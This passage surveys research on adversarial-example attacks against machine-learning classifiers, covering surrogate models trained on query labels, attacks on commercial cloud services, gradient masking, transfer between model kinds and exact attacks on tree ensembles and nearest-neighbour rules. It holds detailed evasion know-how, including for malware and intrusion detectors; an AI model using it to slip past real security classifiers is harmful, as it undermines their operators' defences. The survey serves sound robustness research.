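Each round adds one new input for every existing one, so the set doubles. An attacker who starts with n seeds has used n·2^ρ labels after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 800 labels after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. A service would probably notice an account that sent 100,000 odd-looking images of digits, or at least charge for them.

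*Transferability in Machine Learning*, which the same group published in May 2016, reduces the number with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list so that each has the same chance. The set doubles for the first σ rounds. After that the attacker extends only κ randomly chosen inputs per round, so the total is

n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ).

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 400·7 = 3,600 labels instead of 102,400.

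The same paper introduced the alternating step, which reverses the sign of λ every three rounds. The researchers measured the gain by training surrogate networks to imitate a neural network that classified MNIST digits. With the original procedure, surrogate and target gave the same label on 78.01% of test images. The alternating step raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, which was still higher than with the original procedure and required only about a twenty-eighth as many labels.

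Copying a target this loosely takes far fewer queries than recovering its parameters. In a study of extracting models from online services, Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a neural network. Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters on about 2,000 labels. Their surrogates have a weaker accuracy guarantee, but an attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't need an exact copy.

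### MetaMind

MetaMind was a start-up whose online service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and, after about 36 hours of training, had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its structure or parameters. The service returned probabilities, but they used only the most likely class, to stay within the label-only setting.

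They took 100 seed images from MNIST's test set, which the service had not trained on. After six rounds and 6,400 labels, the surrogate classified 81.20% of test digits correctly. They then used the surrogate to compute a sign step for test images and sent the altered images to MetaMind.

| Perturbation size ε | Altered digits that MetaMind misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.64% |
| 0.10 | 14.86% |
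| 0.20 | 50.28% |
| 0.25 | 73.67% |
| 0.30 | 84.24% |
| 0.50 | 92.16% |

The surrogate misclassified almost 20% of unaltered digits, yet MetaMind misclassified more than 80% of the adversarial images made with it. As with the SVM that stood in for PDFrate's forest, a rough approximation of the target was enough to find a useful direction for changing the input. But the attack needed large perturbations. An ε of 0.1 raised MetaMind's error rate by only about ten percentage points, from about 5% on unaltered digits.

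On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, an ε of 0.3 can turn a black background pixel dark grey and a white stroke light grey. People can see the change but can still read the digit. Goodfellow and colleagues note that nearly all MNIST pixels are either "ink" or "no ink", and that people easily read digits altered by 0.25. At 0.3, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would recover most of the original image. The same change would look much worse on a photograph. It is about 76 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with a change of about one step.

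The attacker also had little control over which error MetaMind made. As ε grew, MetaMind classified most altered digits as 4s or 8s, and at ε = 0.25 it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes this as a general weakness of black-box attacks, which are less able than white-box attacks to move an input into a particular class. The weakness matters more to someone who wants to turn one particular digit on a cheque into another than to someone who wants malware to pass as harmless, for whom it matters little because there is only one wrong class.

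In a second run, the researchers drew the 100 seeds by hand on a laptop trackpad. According to the first version of the paper, this surrogate classified fewer than half of the test digits correctly, yet MetaMind misclassified 83.08% of the adversarial examples made with it at ε = 0.3. The sign step fooled this surrogate on only 54% of test images, compared with 85% for the first surrogate, so the attacker had fewer adversarial examples to send. Still, an attacker can make a usable seed set without ever seeing the target's data, knowing only that the target classifies digits.

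### What affects the success rate

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a network they had trained themselves, so that they could vary one setting at a time. The surrogate's structure made a modest difference. With large perturbations, attacks using surrogates with a different structure from the target succeeded between 72.24% and 80.21% of the time, and a surrogate with the same structure did better. Extra rounds of training raised the success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points for ε below 0.3 and slightly lowered it for ε of 0.4 or more.

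The step λ had a larger effect at moderate perturbation sizes. At ε = 0.25, the target misclassified 22.35% of the adversarial examples made with a surrogate trained at λ = 0.1, and 10.82% of those made with one trained at λ = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the rates were 85.22% and 82.07%. The 22.35% is also far below the 73.67% measured on MetaMind at the same ε, so the success rate on one target poorly predicts the rate on another, even on the same digits.

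They also tried an attack that changes a few pixels completely instead of changing every pixel a little. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* reports that an attacker with the target's parameters could move MNIST digits into a chosen class 97% of the time by changing 4% of the pixels on average, or about 31. When the changes were crafted on a surrogate, changing 56 pixels fooled the target 14.70% of the time on average, and changing 224 fooled it 55.53% of the time, with any wrong class counting as a success. The networks differ between these experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker without the parameters has to make changes that are far more visible.

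### Amazon and Google

The attack on MetaMind used one neural network to imitate another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* extended it to Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API, whose classifiers were not necessarily neural networks. Each service trained a classifier on MNIST digits that the researchers uploaded, and each classifier was about 92% accurate. The researchers again started from 100 test images and used only the labels the services returned. They trained both neural networks and logistic regression models as surrogates, then altered all 10,000 test images with ε = 0.3.

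| Labels used | Surrogate | Misclassified by Amazon | Misclassified by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

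Logistic regression surrogates did better than neural networks after 800 labels, although they are much simpler models. For Amazon, the likely reason is that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which the researchers learned afterwards from the service's documentation. Google did not disclose its method. Neither kind of surrogate was consistently better against Google's classifier, and we can't tell from the success rates what kind of model it was.

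These experiments show that hiding scores and parameters did not protect the targets. They provide much less evidence about decision trees, because MetaMind's neural network and Amazon's logistic regression were differentiable. Both models had gradients, and the surrogate recovered their directions even though the services hid them. Only Google's model might have been piecewise constant, as a decision tree is, and nobody outside the company could check.

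The researchers had also chosen the training data for all three targets, and took most of their seeds from the same collection. The images were small, grey and nearly binary, and the services were automated tools from the mid-2010s, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current system would fare. The researchers attacked only classifiers in their own accounts, and they told the companies about the results.

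### The name "gradient masking"

Papernot and colleagues used their attack to argue against gradient masking, their name for defences that build a model without useful gradients. Their example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. An attacker has trouble computing adversarial examples on such a model directly, but examples made on a smooth version of it often work against the original. As evidence they cite a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, but that paper does not test a nearest-neighbour rule. *Transferability in Machine Learning* tests one, using the soft-min version of the rule.

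The category also includes neural networks deliberately trained to have small input gradients. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* traces the name to defences that train networks this way. One of these, the deep contractive network, is trained with a loss that penalises large derivatives. The penalty made networks harder to attack but also restricted what they could learn.

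A figure in the same paper uses a model with a single input to illustrate why such defences fail. The defended model is flat around each training point and changes its answer further out, like the very sharp soft-min rule in the first section. The surrogate changes its answer in about the same place, but gradually, so the attacker has a slope to follow.

In February 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot made the same argument with their thought experiment about the airplane classifier that stops returning probabilities. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) repeated it nine days later for a wider audience. Withholding the probabilities doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, and an attacker can still find them by training a smooth model, making adversarial examples for it and sending them to the classifier. These examples "very often" work, so hiding the gradient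 gives little protection.

That conclusion depends on how often adversarial examples transfer, which has to be measured by experiment. They transferred to MetaMind "very often" at ε = 0.3, but not at ε = 0.1, where it still labeled about 85% of altered digits correctly. In such cases hiding the gradient may help, since it forces the attacker to make queries and accept larger changes.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* claims that a transfer attack can evade any defence that interferes with the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors. The tests behind this claim covered a handful of defences on small images.

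### A sign that a defence hides errors

Someone testing a defence needs to know whether an attack failed because the defence removed the model's errors or because the gradient no longer leads to them. Comparing a direct attack with a transferred one can help. An attacker who has the target's parameters can do everything an attacker without them can, including training a surrogate, so the direct attack should be at least as strong. If examples made on a surrogate work better than the direct attack, the target's own gradient must have been misleading. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists this comparison among its standard checks for masked gradients.

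Papernot and colleagues had made the comparison for adversarial training. They first tried a crude version on Google's service by adding adversarial examples to the uploaded data and retraining the classifier. The new classifier misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits. They then trained a new surrogate on this classifier's labels and used it to make adversarial examples. The classifier misclassified 94.2% of these after three rounds of surrogate training and 100% after six.

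Proper adversarial training generates new examples against the current model at every training step. The service did not allow this, so the researchers trained target networks on their own machines. They made the adversarial examples for training with the sign step at ε = 0.15 or 0.3, then attacked each network both with sign steps computed on the network itself and with ones computed on a surrogate.

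| ε in training | ε in attack | Success of direct attack | Success of transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained at ε = 0.15 shows clear evidence of masking, because the surrogate's examples fooled it more often than examples made with full knowledge of its parameters. At an attack size of 0.4, the rates were 71.25% and 43.29%, respectively. Some success was expected from both attacks, since they were larger than those the network had trained on.

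With training and attack both at 0.3, the success rates were 1.31% and 0.91%. The surrogate misclassified 93.55% of the same altered images, so the attack worked on the surrogate but rarely transferred to the target. Using a surrogate did not restore the attack's success here, and the simplest explanation is that the training had removed most of the errors a single sign step can reach. When the attack size rose to 0.4, the direct attack was nearly three times as successful as the transferred one, as one would expect if the target's gradient is useful.

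A network that doesn't show the sign may still be vulnerable. Both attacks in the table take a single step, so the comparison would look normal if neither exposed a network's weakness. Goodfellow and Papernot report that networks trained against single-step examples, which take little compute, usually fail against iterative ones, which take more.

Goodfellow and Papernot also write that adversarial training "accidentally" masks gradients. The table supports this for training at 0.15 but not at 0.3. Masking can happen because adversarial training minimizes the network's loss on examples made with the network's own gradient. That loss can fall because the network learns to classify the surrounding inputs correctly, or because its gradient changes so that a step along it produces a harmless example. OpenAI remarks that learning algorithms seem to find the second solution fairly easily when nothing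 rules it out.

The researchers also tested defensive distillation, a defence that some of them had proposed in 2015. A first network learns from ordinary labels, such as "dog". A second network, often with the same structure, then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, such as 95% dog and 5% cat. A setting called the temperature controls how much the training softens these probabilities. The second network's output changes very little around its training points, so its gradients there are small and give a sign step little guidance.

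Papernot and colleagues trained distilled networks on MNIST at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Sign steps computed directly on these networks largely failed, as the defence was designed to ensure, but those computed on a surrogate succeeded at every temperature. The researchers explain this by saying that distillation flattens the target only near its training points, while the undistilled surrogate keeps its slope. Having only labels may have helped the attacker, because labels carry no information about how quickly the underlying scores change, whereas a surrogate trained on the target's probabilities could have become flat in the same places.

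## 2016: How well attacks transfer between kinds of classifier

Unlike the models at MetaMind and Amazon, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule has no hidden gradient for a surrogate to recover. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, which reported the Amazon and Google tests, also measured whether adversarial examples made for one kind of model fool another. Papernot and colleagues hypothesized that transfer is "consistently strong" across machine learning, but their results were less uniform. The decision tree was the easiest of their models to fool and the nearest-neighbour rule was one of the hardest, although both have flat outputs.

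### The models and the attacks on them

The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST digits: a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and the one-nearest-neighbour rule. A sixth classifier, an ensemble, returned the most common answer among the five. To measure transfer, they made adversarial examples for a source model and counted how many a target model misclassified.

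Measuring transfer requires an attack on every source model. The attacks on the neural network and logistic regression used the sign step. The attack on the nearest-neighbour rule applied the sign step to a soft-min version of the rule. The attack on the tree searched for a nearby leaf with a different class and changed only the pixels tested on the path to that leaf.

For the SVM, the researchers used the step against the weight vector w described earlier. This step is orthogonal to the decision boundary, as the paper says elsewhere, but one sentence calls it "orthogonal to the weight vector", evidently by mistake. A step orthogonal to w would leave the score unchanged. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the direction (4, −3) is orthogonal to w. Moving the input (3, 1) along it changes the score by a multiple of 3·4 − 4·3 = 0, so the score stays at 8.

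### Transfer within one kind

For the first experiment, the researchers split the 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained a model of each kind on each set. They then altered 10,000 test images for each of the 25 models, making the changes large enough that the source model got nearly all of them wrong.

Examples made for one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time. Logistic regression has essentially one best solution for a given dataset, so five models trained on similar digits end up with similar weights. Topcuoglu and Lunsford (2021) give much the same explanation in *CY 7790, Lecture 6*, notes from a university class that discussed the paper. The rate between neural networks was at least 49%. SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour models were also vulnerable, but the examples worked noticeably better on the model they were made for than on the other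 four of the same kind.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that wide margins protected the SVMs, and that trees and nearest neighbours may owe their robustness to being non-differentiable. It is hard to see how a missing gradient could protect the target of a transfer attack, because gradients help an attacker make an example, but the target's derivatives don't affect whether it misclassifies that example.

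Differences in the size of the changes could explain some of the result instead. In the second experiment, which compared different kinds of model, the researchers matched the total change across attacks, pairing an SVM step of length 5 with a sign step of ε = 0.25. By that ratio, the sign step of 0.3 in the first experiment corresponds to an SVM step of about 6, but the researchers used 1.5. That was enough to fool the source SVM but may have left many images short of the other SVMs' boundaries. An attacker who wanted the examples to transfer could have moved them further.

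The examples made for trees also involved small changes, since the leaf search alters only a few pixels. Another tree, trained on different images, may test other pixels or use other thresholds.

### Transfer between kinds

For the second experiment, the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images. The changes made to attack the network, logistic regression and the SVM averaged 11.5% of the possible total, or about 90 units, where one unit takes a pixel from black to white. The leaf search's changes averaged 1.05%, or about 8 units. The researchers could not match them to the others because the leaf search has no setting for the size of the change.

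Examples made for logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the tree 87.42%. The tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on the source of the examples. Part of that error comes from the tree's own inaccuracy, since a single tree typically misclassifies more than a tenth of ordinary MNIST digits.

The neural network's error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27%. The lowest figure is about what one would expect on unaltered digits, and probably comes from the tree's examples, which were barely changed. The highest is probably the network's error rate on examples made for the network itself, which the comparison included. If so, examples made for the other kinds of model all fooled it less often. The researchers say that logistic regression's examples transferred better than the network's to every target except the network.

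Papernot and colleagues also describe the nearest-neighbour rule as resilient to examples made for other kinds of model, and the ensemble's results fit that description. On examples made for logistic regression, the error rates of the SVM and the tree add up to 178.85%, so both must have been wrong on at least 78.85% of the images. The ensemble was wrong on only 44.14%, so on at least a third of the images it gave the right answer although two of its five members were wrong. Except in a five-way tie, the right answer needed two votes from the remaining members: the network, the nearest-neighbour rule and the logistic regression under attack. The researchers blame the ensemble's errors on the weakness of its members, but the vote also corrected many of the members' errors.

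These results don't support a simple division between smooth and flat models. The tree is flat and was easy to fool. The nearest-neighbour rule is equally flat, but it was hard to fool with attacks transferred from other models. So was the neural network, which has a usable gradient. Logistic regression and the SVM have simpler gradients than the neural network and were considerably more vulnerable.

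### Why a tree is fragile and a nearest-neighbour rule is not

The difference is probably due to how each model uses the pixels. A tree tests a few pixels one at a time, and changing the outcome of a single test can send the image to a leaf with another class. Suppose an image passes through twelve tests, and a perturbation has a one-in-five chance of reversing each. If the reversals are independent, at least one test changes with probability 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. Some of the new leaves will have the same class as the old one, but the attacker still has many chances to reach a different class.

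The nearest-neighbour rule adds up differences over all the pixels. Let a be the training image closest to the input x, and b an image of another class. The rule prefers a because the squared distance to b is larger by

G = ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖².

Adding a perturbation δ changes this gap to G − 2δ·(b − a). The squared length of δ cancels because it is added to both squared distances. The image b becomes the closer one when 2δ·(b − a) exceeds G. In the one-dimensional example, a is 0, b is 1 and x is 0.4, so G is 0.2 and δ must exceed 0.1, as before.

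With 784 pixels, the perturbation has to look somewhat like b − a, the difference between two real digits, to change the label. A perturbation computed on logistic regression follows that model's weights instead. If it is nearly at right angles to b − a, it moves the input away from both training images by about the same amount, and the label stays the same.

If any perturbation that touches many pixels is likely to reverse one of the tree's tests, random noise of the same size might also fool the tree. The study doesn't compare the attack with random noise, so we can't tell how much the surrogate's gradient contributed to the tree's high error rates. Those rates do show that the tree's flat output didn't protect it.

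### Attacking nearest neighbours through a smooth version

The nearest-neighbour rule resists adversarial examples made on other models, but it may still have many of its own. In the within-kind experiment, Papernot and colleagues found that sign steps computed on the soft-min version fooled the original rule, and did so more often than they fooled nearest-neighbour models trained on other images. The smooth version therefore gives a usable attack direction in 784 dimensions as well as in one.

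However, the paper's soft-min is barely smoother than the rule itself. Its weights fall off exponentially with squared distance, which adds up over hundreds of pixels. If the closest 7 is at a squared distance of 30 and the closest 9 at 50, the weight of the 9 is smaller by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The formula has no setting to make the fall-off gentler. The slope can then round to zero, as it did for the sharp soft-min in the one-dimensional example.

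Sitawarin (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, later smoothed a different part of the rule. The classifier under attack relies on the 75 training images nearest the input, so it in effect sets a distance threshold and counts the images within it. Sitawarin replaced this all-or-nothing count with a sigmoid, so that a training image gains influence gradually as the input approaches it, and followed the resulting gradient.

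The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 95.74% to 9.89%. The average perturbation had a length of 6.565, close to the length of 7 that results from changing all 784 pixels by 0.25. A simpler baseline, the "mean attack", reduced accuracy to 5.89% but needed an average length of 8.611. Sitawarin notes that most of the changes were visible or altered what the image seemed to show. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for the one-nearest-neighbour rule of 2016, partly because this classifier compares images by the angle between them rather than by ordinary distance. They do suggest that an attacker with a better direction can fool a nearest-neighbour classifier on digits by making a large change.

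*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers perform poorly on high-dimensional data, which includes most real-world datasets. Designers who want the robustness of these classifiers therefore often use a neural network to extract features first. This restores accuracy, but it puts a differentiable model in front of the non-differentiable classifier.

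### How closely a surrogate can copy each target

The models in the experiments so far were trained on the digits' true labels. Papernot and colleagues also used the query procedure from the previous section to train surrogates on the labels each target returned, then measured how often surrogate and target agreed on the MNIST test images. The ranges cover the original procedure, a version with the alternating step, and a version with both the alternating step and reservoir sampling.

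| Target | Neural network surrogate | Logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78–89% | 65–69% |
| Logistic regression | 82–89% | 72–84% |
| Linear SVM | 77–84% | 72–82% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82–86% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 49–63% | 34–42% |

The researchers suggest that the tree is hard to copy because it is non-differentiable, but the shape of its boundary is a better explanation. The nearest-neighbour rule is also non-differentiable, and a neural network copied it about as well as it copied an SVM. Each test in the tree compares one pixel with a threshold, so the tree's boundary is made of flat pieces at right angles to each other. Logistic regression can produce only straight boundaries, while a neural network can fit the corners if it is trained on enough labels.

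Suppose a decision tree has two inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs A if both are at most 0.5 and B otherwise. Its boundary has a single corner. Among straight boundaries that weight both inputs equally, the best fit is x₁ + x₂ = 2/3, which misclassifies a twelfth of the input square. The boundary of a tree that classifies digits has many more corners, spread over hundreds of dimensions.

The attacker's way of choosing queries adds to the difficulty, because each new query differs from an old one by 0.1 in nearly every pixel. If the tree's label changes, one pixel may be responsible, but the surrogate's training data don't show which one. The alternating step improved agreement with every other target but slightly reduced it for the tree. Reservoir sampling then lowered the neural surrogate's agreement with the tree by another 12 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the other targets,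 so having few labels also hurt most on the tree.

As with PDFrate and MetaMind, attacks can transfer even when the surrogate agrees poorly with the target. The two-input tree gives the input (0.4, 0.4) the label A, but the surrogate with its boundary at 2/3 wrongly gives it the label B, since 0.4 + 0.4 is more than 2/3. The surrogate's score for B still rises with both inputs, so a sign step with ε = 0.15 leads to (0.55, 0.55). The tree labels this point B because it crosses both thresholds, though crossing either would have been enough.

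In lecture slides for the machine learning security seminar *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*, Oprea (2021) lists as a limitation of the study that adversarial examples "do not transfer to decision trees". The measured transfer rates of 47% to 89% contradict this. Oprea's proposed explanation is that a tree's boundary is very different from those of the other models, which fits the agreement rates much better. The tree was hard to imitate but easy to fool, and the opposite was true of the nearest-neighbour rule.

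SVMs failed as surrogates for a different reason. An SVM trained on another SVM's answers matched it on 79.80% of test images, but SVMs matched the neural network and the logistic regression on only about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Adversarial examples made for an SVM trained on real digits had transferred well, so the problem was in learning from the queries. The researchers had to devise a separate rule for this step when the surrogate was an SVM.

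The study does not report how often examples made on surrogates of the tree and the nearest-neighbour rule fooled the originals. This gap matters for non-differentiable targets, and the Amazon and Google tests don't fill it. The study does report how closely the surrogates copied the two classifiers, and how well attacks transferred to both from models trained on the true labels.

### Evidence from other data

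The transfer rates between kinds of classifier were measured under conditions that favour the attacker. The source and target models were trained on exactly the same images, and the perturbations were large. MNIST is also an easy dataset, as Topcuoglu and Lunsford remark.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) used the same digits and added the missing comparison with random noise, although not for trees. The experiment used 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, with each SVM trained on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Both kinds of model were fairly robust to random perturbations. Examples made for one network often fooled the other networks, and they fooled the SVMs to some extent. Examples made for the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than random perturbations did. This agrees with the 2016 finding that neural networks resist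 examples from simpler models, and shows that transfer can work much better in one direction than the other.

Outside image recognition, tests on trees mostly use forests. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) concerns a bank that classifies loan applicants with a neural network. The method alters an applicant's details until the network changes its decision, to explain what the decision depended on. The researchers also gave the altered applications to a random forest of 100 trees trained on the same data. Over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, 86.1% of the altered applications also fooled the forest. For 95.2% of applicants, at least one altered application fooled it.

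That rate is as high as the single tree's in 2016, and it was achieved without the advantage of MNIST's black-and-white pixels. But the researchers counted only applicants whom the network and the forest had classified the same way before the alteration, which leaves out cases where the network predicts the forest's decisions poorly. The alterations were also meant as explanations, so they didn't have to go unnoticed.

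With small changes, the success rate can be much lower. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports attacks on a random forest that detects malware, again with a neural network as the surrogate. At ε = 0.01, a single sign step fooled the forest 18.9% of the time and an iterative attack 16.0%. Relative to its success on the surrogate, the single step transferred on average 19.4% better than the iterative attack. The paper attributes this to repeated steps fitting the example to peculiarities of the surrogate's boundary that the forest doesn't share.

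In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), which attacks language models that classify network traffic, the choice of surrogate made little difference on average. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, examples made on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time and examples made on XGBoost's boosted trees 50.1%. The differences were larger on some datasets. On one, logistic regression led XGBoost by 56.6% to 47.9%, while on another a small neural network did best, with 39.6% against 34.3% for logistic regression and 28.7% for XGBoost. Simple surrogates had also done well in 2016, but the targets here were differentiable internally, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks on trees.

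By 2026 researchers routinely used transfer to test models without a gradient. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) makes adversarial examples on a convolutional network and tests a random forest on them, citing transfer between architectures as a "well-known fact". The 2016 transfer rates range from under 1% to over 90%, which is a reason for caution about such tests. A forest that withstands examples made for a neural network may still fail on examples made using the forest's own thresholds.

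## 2015–2026: Direct attacks on trees and nearest neighbours, and attacks by query alone

An attacker who has a complete decision tree or nearest-neighbour rule needs neither a gradient nor a surrogate. The tree's thresholds, or the rule's training points, determine exactly where the label changes, so the attacker can compute the smallest change to an input that alters its label. This computation also measures the model's robustness, which a failed gradient attack doesn't. An attacker who doesn't have the model can send it queries, use the answers to locate the decision boundary, and follow it.

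### Searching a single tree

The leaf search that Papernot and colleagues used in 2016 starts at the leaf the input reaches. It goes up to the last test on the path and looks for a leaf of another class on the other side of that test. If there is none, it moves up one test and looks again. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes the tested features so that the input reaches it.

The leaf search finds a leaf that is close in the tree but may be far away in the input space. Suppose a tree outputs B when x₁ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it outputs A if x₂ is below 0.9 and B if x₂ is at least 0.9. The input (0.4, 0.2) gets the label A. The leaf search tries the other branch of the x₂ test first and raises x₂ by 0.7, although raising x₁ by 0.1 would have been enough to change the label to B.

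Finding the smallest change is hardly more work. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, because every test on the path sets an upper or lower limit on one feature. The attacker measures the distance from the input to the box of every leaf with a different class, then moves the input to the closest box. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) compared this exact search with the leaf search on nine datasets whose features run from 0 to 1. The leaf search's perturbations, measured by the largest change to any feature, were on average between 1.2 and 5 times as large as necessary, depending on the dataset.

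### The smallest change to an ensemble

Checking every leaf is no longer feasible when a model combines many trees, because each combination of one leaf per tree can give a different region. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has about 10¹²⁰ combinations, though most are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, first released in 2015, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

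Suppose an ensemble has three trees with one test each: x₁ < 0.5, x₁ < 0.8 and x₂ < 0.6. Each tree contributes −1 if its test holds and +1 if it doesn't. The label is A if the sum is negative and B if it is positive. The input (0.4, 0.4) passes all three tests, so its sum is −3.

The unknowns p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1 if the corresponding test still holds after the change and 0 if it doesn't. They have to satisfy two constraints:

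- p₁ ≤ p₂, because a number below 0.5 is also below 0.8.
- 3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) > 0, because the new score must be positive. At most one test may therefore still hold.

Three combinations remain. With (0, 1, 0), the attacker raises x₁ to 0.5 and x₂ to 0.6. With (0, 0, 1), the attacker raises only x₁, to 0.8. With (0, 0, 0), the attacker raises x₁ to 0.8 and x₂ to 0.6. If the limit applies to each component, (0, 1, 0) needs the smallest ε, 0.2. An attacker who wants to change as few features as possible would choose (0, 0, 1) and raise x₁ by 0.4. Raising x₁ to 0.5 without changing x₂ lifts the score to −1 and leaves the label at A.

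Larger trees need an additional unknown for every leaf, with constraints that select exactly one leaf per tree and make that choice consistent with the test results. The score is the sum of the values at the selected leaves. The attacker can also add constraints that describe valid inputs, such as requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be 1.

The solver can take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every ensemble. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into trees. Each tree represents one clause and adds 1 to the score if the input satisfies that clause. Otherwise, it subtracts the number of trees, so the total is positive only if the input satisfies every clause. But the solver finished in an acceptable time on ensembles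 from ordinary training methods.

### How brittle the ensembles were

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then looked for the smallest change that would fool each one on 100 test images that all seven had classified correctly. The two tree ensembles were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% for 1,000 boosted trees and 0.20% for a random forest of 80 trees. They were also the easiest to fool, whether the researchers measured the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance or the largest change to any one pixel. An SVM with a radial kernel, which also had an error rate of 0.25%, seemed to be the hardest to fool.

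The comparison was slightly uneven. The solver found the exact smallest change that would fool the trees, but the researchers attacked the SVM and a neural network with gradient descent and other searches that may have missed smaller changes. Those two models could be less robust than they looked. But the solver also found exact minima for a classifier that takes the highest of 30 linear scores for each digit, and that classifier was harder to fool than the forest at the same error rate.

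The experiment also supports the explanation that trees are fragile because they rely on a few pixels at a time. Two logistic regressions had the same error rate, but the one whose training concentrated its weight on a few pixels was considerably more fragile.

Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees with what they call adversarial boosting. Boosting adds one tree at a time to correct the errors of the trees before it. Before adding each tree, they used a faster, approximate attack to make an altered copy of every training image, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels, and then trained the new tree on the originals and copies together. To choose a pixel, the attack goes down each tree once and records which leaves it could reach by changing a single pixel, and what value that pixel would need. It makes the best change and repeats the process. The attack is a form of finite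 differences that works on a step function, because the trees' thresholds determine how large each step has to be.

After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its error rate fell slightly, to 0.20%, and fooling it required changing more pixels than fooling the SVM did. By the other three measures, it had become easier to fool than the original trees. The solver couldn't finish on the hardened model even in a day, so the researchers used the best change it found within an hour. The true minimum may be smaller, so the gain in pixels could be overstated. The losses on the other three measures are certain, because the changes the solver found were already smaller than the exact minima for the original trees.

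An adversarial example made for one tree may fail on another that performs equally well. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) applied the exact attack to the best decision tree on each of six datasets, then tested the resulting examples on other trees with nearly the same performance. Trees whose predictions differed more from the attacked tree's withstood the examples better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four datasets. Switching trees could therefore defeat an attack prepared in advance, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who obtained the new tree and ran the search again.

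### The distance to a nearest-neighbour boundary

As the previous section showed, a perturbation δ moves an input x closer to b, a training point of another class, than to its nearest neighbour a when 2δ·(b − a) exceeds ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖². A perturbation of a given length contributes most to the left side if it points in the direction of b − a, which makes δ·(b − a) equal to ‖δ‖·‖b − a‖. The smallest sufficient length is therefore

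(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

This is the distance from x to the bisector, the flat surface halfway between a and b. In the one-dimensional example it is 0.1, as before. If a digit's squared distance is 30 from a and 50 from b, and the squared distance between a and b is 60, then its distance to the bisector is 20/(2·√60), or about 1.3. Changing one pixel from black to white and another by about 0.8 moves the digit that far.

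If the limit applies to each pixel instead, the attacker should raise by ε every pixel whose value is higher in b than in a, and lower by ε every pixel whose value is lower. The sum of the absolute pixel differences between a and b then replaces the length ‖a − b‖ in the formula. If that sum is 80, ε has to be 20/160 = 0.125.

Earlier attackers had often moved the input straight towards b, which can take it much farther than necessary. Suppose a is (0, 0), b is (1, 0) and the input is (0.4, 2). The boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5, so the input can reach it by moving 0.1 to the right. If it moved towards b, it would have to travel about 0.35 to reach the same line. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that the ratio between these two distances can be arbitrarily large.

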